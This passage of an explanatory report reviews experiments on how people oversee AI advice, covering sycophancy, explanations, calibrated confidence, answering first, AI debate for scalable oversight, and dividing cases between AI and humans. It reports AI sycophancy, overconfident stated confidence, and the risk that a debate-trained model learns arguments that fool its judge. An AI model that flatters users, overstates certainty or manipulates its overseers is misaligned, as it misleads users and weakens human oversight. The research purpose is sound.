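Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of flattering personal advice, the big increase came earlier, when the models learned from example replies and their scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84%.

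These models had up to 8 billion parameters, and their developers did not train them on live ratings from millions of ChatGPT users. The finding is therefore compatible with OpenAI's account. Ratings can make a model much more sycophantic, but a good deal of sycophancy would probably remain without them.

### Do users want a franker model?

Naveed and Fain's experiments suggest that ratings could also penalise a franker model. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four personas. Participants rated the objective persona lower than the default for respect, satisfaction and trust. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the default. Training a model on these ratings would push it away from the persona that had been more accurate under pressure.

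The policy questions had no right answers and the accuracy tests were separate, so participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers over right ones. The objective persona may also have seemed cold. Its instructions changed both how readily it agreed and how it expressed itself, so the experiment can't show which change people disliked. In a second experiment, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever persona they used, so the objective persona's frankness had no detectable benefit.

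Making the model more sycophantic than the default did not improve its ratings either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic decisions, participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. There was also weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

The two studies are consistent if people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. Approval fell when the model became franker in Naveed and Fain's study, and when it became more flattering in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies on their tasks and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Market pressure may therefore not make chatbots increasingly flattering, but it gives companies little reason to make them franker.

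Developers can still choose to make a model less sycophantic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that after training aimed at this problem, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and that it improved in other areas too. These figures come from Anthropic's own classifier, and a lower score doesn't guarantee better advice. But the improvement didn't depend on users noticing the flattery or giving it a thumbs-down.

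## Do explanations, deciding first or hearing the other side keep judgement independent?

A hospital or bank usually can't retrain the AI it buys, but it can decide what staff see and in what order. It could show the AI's reasons and confidence, hide the advice until people have answered for themselves, or present a case for each possible answer. All of these leave the decision with the person, but any of them can make people reject more good advice. They help only if the extra errors people catch outnumber the extra right answers they overturn.

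### Reasons that persuade either way

Explanations should help people catch an AI's mistakes if wrong answers come with bad reasons that a careful reader would notice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with about 100 people in each condition. Participants classified beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as the sentence in the review that best supported the AI's answer.

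The AI classified 84% of the beer reviews correctly, and people working alone classified 82% correctly. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw a reason scored 88%, and reasons brought no significant gain on the book reviews or logic questions either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw reasons did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, reasons improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and soon learned to be wary.

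Those reasons were only a sentence or two long, whereas a language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting any answer. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans two-option factual questions that most people get wrong. GPT-4o wrote explanations for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others. Some answers also came with links to web pages. The last column of the table assumes the AI is right half the time.

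| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less likely to want to ask follow-up questions. When an answer was wrong, people wanted to ask one 65% of the time if it came without an explanation or links, but 28% of the time if it came with an explanation.

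Links worked better, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. With links, people took about 11 seconds longer on a question when the AI was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. People opened a link only 28% of the time, and some said that just having links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but a model that cited irrelevant pages might gain the same credibility.

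Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and people were more accurate when they saw one of these. For example, one explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people with a high-school education saw AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance examination. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones (the latter calculated from the published scores). Those who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% of the right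 answers and 55% of the wrong ones. With a justification that another model wrote afterwards, the figures were 75% and 58%.

A summary of the reasoning, which is what most commercial chatbots display, made little difference (65% and 52%). Each group had only 25 people, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. The increases for right answers are larger and suggest that full reasoning can give some useful information even to people who can't solve the problem.

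Readers may also judge a model's reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment with errors planted in chains of reasoning. People's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's final answer. Reading the reasoning will therefore do little to protect someone who already shares the model's mistake.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for such disappointing results. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully and may just accept the AI's answer. An explanation should help when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

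Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations help people reject wrong AI advice. An AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.

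The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When participants received the same route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), they accepted wrong exits about as often as people given no explanation. Tracing each step was nearly as much work as solving the maze. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when right answers earned them more money.

This matches the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile. A reviewer who sensibly skips a £2 check that saves an expected £1.20 would do the check if a highlighted passage cut its cost to 50p.

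The mazes were a favourable test of explanations, however, because a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. A model's argument for a wrong diagnosis may contain only true statements but leave out the test result that contradicts the diagnosis. In practice, the closest equivalents to the highlighted route are links and highlighted extracts, which help only with errors that are visible in the source. If an AI extracts an emissions figure from a company report, highlighting the table cell would help a reviewer notice a wrong digit, but it would do little for the reviewers in Beck and colleagues' experiment who had the right table and misunderstood the rules.

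### Can reviewers rely on an AI's stated confidence?

A confidence figure could direct reviewers to the answers that most need checking, but only if it is calibrated and varies from answer to answer. An AI that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use that figure to choose which answers to check.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and how sure they were of each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the *Brier score*, which is the average of

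(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors are expensive. Lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and honestly stated 25% each time would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A model can also lower its score by answering more questions correctly, so a low score doesn't by itself prove that the model can identify its limits.

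Overconfidence is most dangerous when a model says it is nearly certain, because a reviewer will then stop checking. In the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the models usually stated 90% to 100% confidence. In that range, OpenAI's models stated about 98% on average but were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's models were close to calibrated in the plain test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

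The gap can be far wider in research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its average chance at 62% and settled about 10%. A calibrated model would have settled about 62%, even though it chose the problems itself.

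One participant in Bansal and colleagues' study said of the AI, which was called Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." This rule is reasonable if the AI's confidence is calibrated, but if a model states 98% confidence and is right 82% of the time, someone following the rule would accept 18 wrong answers in every 100.

Even a more detailed display of an AI's uncertainty may not lead to better decisions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The others saw either a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words with high uncertainty.

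People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more. The single bar and the diagram didn't raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, as if looking at the AI's uncertainty could replace checking its facts. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates, so the experiment tests the displays that current methods produce, not what a well-calibrated display could do. But good calibration may not be enough. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions. People still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

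### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing tries to change the reviewer's behaviour instead of the information on the screen. In the experiment that popularised the idea in AI research, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

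Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
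| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People followed wrong AI advice a quarter less often when the design forced them to think, but this did not restore their independence. On the questions the AI got wrong, people using such a design were right 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had never had an AI.

Forcing also did not improve accuracy over all the questions. Since people caught more of the AI's errors with forcing but got nearly the same total right, they must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. That loss would matter more in a task where the AI was right more than 75% of the time.

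The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is weak evidence for answering first in particular. Participants found the forcing designs somewhat more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a hospital that introduced such a step might help its more reflective staff more than others.

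Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs helped least with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also mentions a design that showed people only part of the AI's solution. These people relied on wrong answers less than people given no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still.

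In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions meant to make people think critically about AI output on longer tasks. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for tasks such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, and others did both or neither.

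People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no forcing question. Doing both exercises didn't help more than looking for assumptions alone, although participants rated the combination most helpful.

Even the order of those groups is uncertain. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the ranking reversed, and people who looked for assumptions came out less accurate than those given no question. The adjusted analysis also reversed the difference between faulty and sound tasks, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong feedback. Either way, these results are weak evidence for adding such questions to office software.

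### What a first answer is worth

Unlike clicking or waiting, answering first has the advantage of producing an opinion that the advice for that case can't have influenced. Suppose each case has two possible answers, a reviewer is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree on about 26, with the reviewer right in about 8 and the AI in about 18.

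Disagreement therefore flags 8 of the AI's 10 errors, but the reviewer still has to work out which disagreements those are. Always keeping the first answer gives the reviewer 80% accuracy, while always switching to the AI's answer gives 90%, the same as the AI alone. To beat the AI, the reviewer must settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, perhaps by looking at the case again or asking a colleague.

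The drawback is that somebody has to work through all 100 cases in full, which uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. If the reviewer's errors resemble the AI's, the same amount of work will also produce fewer useful disagreements.

People may also stick to an answer once they have given it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 people who answered reasoning puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident. This is sensible if their confidence matches their accuracy, but people who are confidently wrong may keep their wrong answers.

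These figures don't show that writing down an answer made people stubborn, because everyone wrote one down. To test this, researchers would have to compare these people with others who formed a view without recording it. In Anthropic's farm trial, participants who had taken a side abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which is evidence against a strong commitment effect.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't protect people from the influence of its advice on earlier cases, as Glickman and Sharot's face experiment showed. Recording those first answers would at least let an employer compare them with answers from before the AI arrived and see any drift towards its bias. A log of final decisions can't separate that drift from the effect of the AI's advice on the current case.

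### Arguments for both answers

Reviewers who see only the case for the AI's answer have to think of the opposing case themselves. A two-sided design asks the AI to write both. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against the AI's answer accepted 68% of its right answers and 47% of its wrong ones. The 47% was the lowest acceptance rate for wrong answers in any group.

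Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The totals don't clearly support this, since people who read the model's full reasoning judged the same share of answers correctly (60.4%). The two groups made different mistakes, because readers of the full reasoning accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers than readers of the two-sided arguments did.

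Whether it is worse to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on how good the AI is. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, which favours suspicion. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, the two-sided group would have judged about 66% of answers correctly and the full-reasoning group about 73%. Both would have done much worse than the 90% they could get by accepting every answer. People would probably accept more answers from a better AI, but encouraging doubt does more harm as the AI improves.

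Larger studies haven't found much benefit. Bansal and colleagues showed people reasons for the AI's two most likely answers instead of just one, and found no significant difference in accuracy on any of their three tasks. When they showed the second set of reasons only if the AI was unsure, people agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but didn't become more accurate overall.

A chatbot that argues against its user may also seem biased, as the disagreeable ones did in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments. Users may more readily accept an AI that presents both cases side by side than one that plays devil's advocate, though none of these experiments compared the two.

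### Research that confirms the AI's mistake

In *Confirmation Bias*, a paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving people time and outside sources is a better safeguard than giving them more text from the AI. The study was part of the search for *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

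The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They were told that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received, with each answer, a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it.

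GPT-4 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the checking questions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%. After hours of research, both groups scored about the same as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. The checking questions did not help, and in the first batch of participants, those who had them did slightly worse.

The questions were part of the problem. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of the questions it suggested would lead a non-expert towards the truth. An AI that has misunderstood a problem may be bad at suggesting questions that reveal its mistake.

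More worryingly, participants' confidence in the AI's wrong answers rose after they did their research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so concluded it was right. A little extra confidence is reasonable in that situation. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their estimate to about 81%.

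But the 30% who do find the contradiction should lose all confidence in the wrong answer. If everyone weighed their findings properly, average confidence in the wrong answers would fall to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, so participants were either giving too much weight to evidence for the AI's answer or finding too little evidence against it. The topics were hard for lay people, and a lawyer researching the legal questions might have done much better.

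Conversation with the AI did no better. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed questions from the same fields with an older model, GPT-3.5, which got 75% right on its own. Half only had the conversation and answered 69% correctly, significantly worse than the model alone. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both answers and got 73% right, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's score. Seeing the arguments may have reduced the loss in accuracy, but there was no sign that it made people useful as a check on the model.

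Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people and a chatbot together did better than either alone. On factual questions, people whose final answer was right had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for those whose answer was wrong. People who hadn't consulted the chatbot at all did best. The researchers suspect that people simply answered when they knew and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't.

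A person who knows 30% of the answers for certain and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, where it is right 70% of the time, scores 79% without checking anything. This strategy stops working as questions get harder and people know fewer of the answers. The pattern isn't proof, because people hold longer conversations about questions they find difficult.

### Two AIs argue and a person judges

*Debate*, proposed in 2018, goes further than a two-sided explanation because the two sides reply to each other. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. A single chatbot can mislead by leaving out inconvenient facts, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to supply them.

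In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten obscure scientific and technological subjects. About half the participants in each experiment began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, each side made three contributions of up to 100 words. In the comparison group, a single adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

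| How people received the arguments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then votes combined and weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, and the single adviser did not. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it. The two groups' final scores also differed by less than their gains did, and with about 100 people in each experiment, a nine-point gap could be due to chance.

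Combining several people's votes after a debate gave the best results. Letting them discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all the judges in that analysis.

According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier results, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't read. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This makes sense if debate helps mainly because one side brings out facts the other has left out.

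The single adviser in these studies is a weak baseline. It is wrong half the time by design, so a person who always believes it scores 50%. An ordinary assistant gives its best answer, and Recchia and colleagues' GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Before Carro and colleagues' results appeared, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with a leading model that simply gives its best answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't provide one. For an employer with a generally reliable assistant, the comparison with that kind of model is the one that matters.

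The 50% adviser does represent one important danger: a capable model that argues for something false. The extended version of Recchia and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study of this problem by Khan and colleagues. When people and models judged a single adviser's case, they agreed more with stronger advisers and so became less accurate, but debates between stronger models helped them. If models become more persuasive, hearing an opposing adviser may become more useful.

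An AI can judge a debate instead of a person, but the replacement is risky. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. On disputed factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while AI judges imitating particular people were right up to 78.5% of the time. A model trained to win debates could also learn which arguments fool its judge, whether human or AI.

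The designs protect against different failures, and most cost either time or good advice:

| Design | What it could protect against | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Errors that show in the reasoning | Weak: people accept more right and wrong answers | Reading time, and fewer follow-up questions |
| Links or highlighted evidence | Errors a reader can check quickly | Moderate: agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68% | 11 to 30 seconds per question, and unearned credibility if nobody opens the links |
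| Stated confidence | Checking the wrong cases | Weak: many models are overconfident, and displays didn't reliably improve accuracy | False reassurance when a confident answer is wrong |
| Answering first | Anchoring on the advice for the current case | Mixed: forcing designs cut the following of wrong advice from 64% to 48%, but some later tests failed | The full work of every case, and more good advice rejected |
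| Arguments for both answers | One-sided persuasion | Weak: fewer wrong answers accepted in a small study, no gain in larger ones | More good advice rejected, especially from an accurate AI |
| AI-written checking questions | Unfocused research | None: 73% right with them and 74% without | Time spent on unhelpful questions |
| Debate with a human judge | Mistaken beliefs and selective arguments | Promising: accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, with no proven advantage over a usually reliable adviser | Up to 600 words to read per question, and more judges for the best results |

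## When should the AI stay silent, and when should it decide alone?

Links, forcing steps and debates keep a person working on every case alongside the AI. An organisation can instead divide the cases, so that the AI decides some alone, people decide others alone, and people use the AI's advice only for the rest.

Dividing the cases makes sense because an AI's overall accuracy can hide large differences between them. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on half its cases and 55% of the time on the other half, or 75% overall. To improve on it, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one in the first half, but only about 1.2 times as likely in the second. The same reviewer could easily improve the results in the second half and worsen them in the first.

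### A rule for dividing the cases

The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a rule for making the division. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that it is. Let *V(x)* be how often people classify a statement correctly after seeing *x*. An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. It would be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}, meaning the larger of the two numbers. Automation is therefore more accurate wherever

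V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}

Suppose the AI rates 100 statements at 0.95, and people who see this figure classify 88 of them correctly. They might have corrected three of the AI's five errors but overturned ten of its 95 right answers. The AI would have got 95 right alone, so under the rule it decides these statements alone. If the AI rates another 100 at 0.55 and people get 65 of those right, people should decide them.

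Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could follow it whenever they had nothing better to go on. So if *V* is below the AI's accuracy, people must be misusing the information they have, but a company can apply the rule without knowing how. It can measure *V* from past decisions people made after seeing the AI's probability, then use it to predict how well a new design would work. These predictions assume that people respond to "70%" the same way whether it describes one statement or the average of a group.

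### Five designs for checking facts

Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule in two stages. In the first, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. GPT-4o, which had no internet access, gave them a probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each right answer.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). They did much better than GPT-4o when it was unsure, getting 62% right where it gave a probability of 50%, but worse when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

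The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested them on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
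| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI's confidence was high were also slightly easier for people.

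Dividing the cases between people and the AI was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help. These gains are small, but average human time per statement fell from 45 seconds to 20, because people never saw the statements that the AI decided.

Showing people the AI's view of the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI was unsure about all of these statements, and learning that it rates one at 45% rather than 60% doesn't help much. A statistical formula that combined each person's answer with the AI's probability reached only 75.3%, so cleverer collaboration had little room to do better.

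These participants were lay people who spent under a minute on each statement. Professional fact-checkers would probably have a higher *V*, so they should decide more of the cases. Another organisation could reuse the method but would have to measure its own cut-off points.

### Too much faith in their own information

People who give a confident AI too little weight may distrust it, or they may be too sure of what they found out themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's assessment with their own and concluded that overconfidence in their own was the main problem. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave the AI. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

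This suggests that telling people how reliable an AI is would help less than teaching them how often they are wrong. Teaching them this may be hard, since participants saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%, but the researchers estimate that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

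The explanation may not apply to professionals. An earlier study, which Agarwal also worked on, found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. The Danish doctors who discounted an AI as accurate as a dipstick test fit that description.

### A better model leaves people less to do

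In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with web access, replaced GPT-4o. They combined the *V* they measured in 2024 with each model's probabilities for 5,000 statements, without running a new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
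| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having a person decide every case was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but it would be more than three points worse with Sol. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but in most of these cases they were barely more accurate than the model. The benefit of involving them would fall from more than two points to less than half a point.

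Even that calculation may be too generous to people, because it assumes they do as well on the statements Sol can't settle as on those GPT-4o couldn't. A statement that a strong model can't settle with web access is probably harder for a person with a search engine too. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found the answer key wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol is probably more accurate than its score suggests.

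### When clinicians hear that the AI has abstained

The fact-checkers did about as well without the AI's view of uncertain cases, but in medicine, withholding advice had a side effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each needs a different treatment.

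Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, at least one of the AI's predictions was potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one the researchers had marked for withholding.

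| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who didn't have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left patients with the condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments that wrong advice had caused. But clinicians left as many sick patients untreated as when its advice was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

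Clinicians may have read the AI's silence as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box acknowledging that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". In Skitka's flight simulator, students also missed events when the aid stayed silent, but they had no notice that it was abstaining. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn clinicians' attention away from the missing one. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and abstains on pneumonia, heart failure may seem to explain everything. In an earlier conservation experiment, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, withholding did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

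The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the missed treatments. The researchers also compared each group with the unaided cases, not with the other groups, which makes the recovery from 50% to 55% less certain. They used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice.

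Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in their practice, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people what an abstention means. But the experienced group also included more men, more older clinicians and more fully trained physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

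### A queue full of similar cases

An AI that passes on only its difficult cases also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied *learning to defer*, in which developers train a system to choose which cases to send to a person. It found that these systems send a disproportionate share of the kinds of cases that were rare in their training data. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three systems that each passed on about 10% of all cases passed on between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

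A hospital might want that, but it can fill the queue mostly with one type of case. When the researchers removed most photographs of one galaxy type from the training data, that type made up about 90% of the queue under two of the systems and 67% under the third.

Pesenti and colleagues had 226 participants each classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without AI advice or feedback. Everyone's photographs came from the same pool, but the proportion of smooth galaxies varied. Participants classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when these made up a tenth of the photographs they saw, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they made up nine-tenths. Participants also became worse at recognising galaxies that were not smooth as those became more common.

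This is the opposite of the usual finding in airport security and cancer screening, where people tend to miss things that rarely appear. The researchers suggest a *test-taker's effect*, named after students who doubt a correct answer because they have just ticked the same letter four times in a row. Participants who expected a fair mix may have called some smooth galaxies "not smooth" to balance their answers.

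To support their explanation, the researchers report that in the lopsided queues, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were wrong more often than those who changed after a short run. That would happen even if runs had no effect on people's answers. In a queue that is 90% smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the next change is to "not smooth", which is seldom right. After a short run, more of the changes are back to "smooth", which is usually right. The drop in accuracy is therefore well supported, but the researchers' explanation for it isn't.

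Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers what mix of cases to expect as a remedy, but did not test it. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers had that information. When the AI withheld its assessment of the uncertain statements, the screen still showed that 57% of them were true.

### Who reads a mammogram?

Breast screening is the best-tested real-world example of dividing work with an AI. MASAI, the large Swedish trial described earlier, used an AI to decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or the usual two. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

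The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. A person still made every decision, but most scans had no second reader to notice if the first had followed a wrong suggestion, as many readers did in Dratsch and colleagues' laboratory study.

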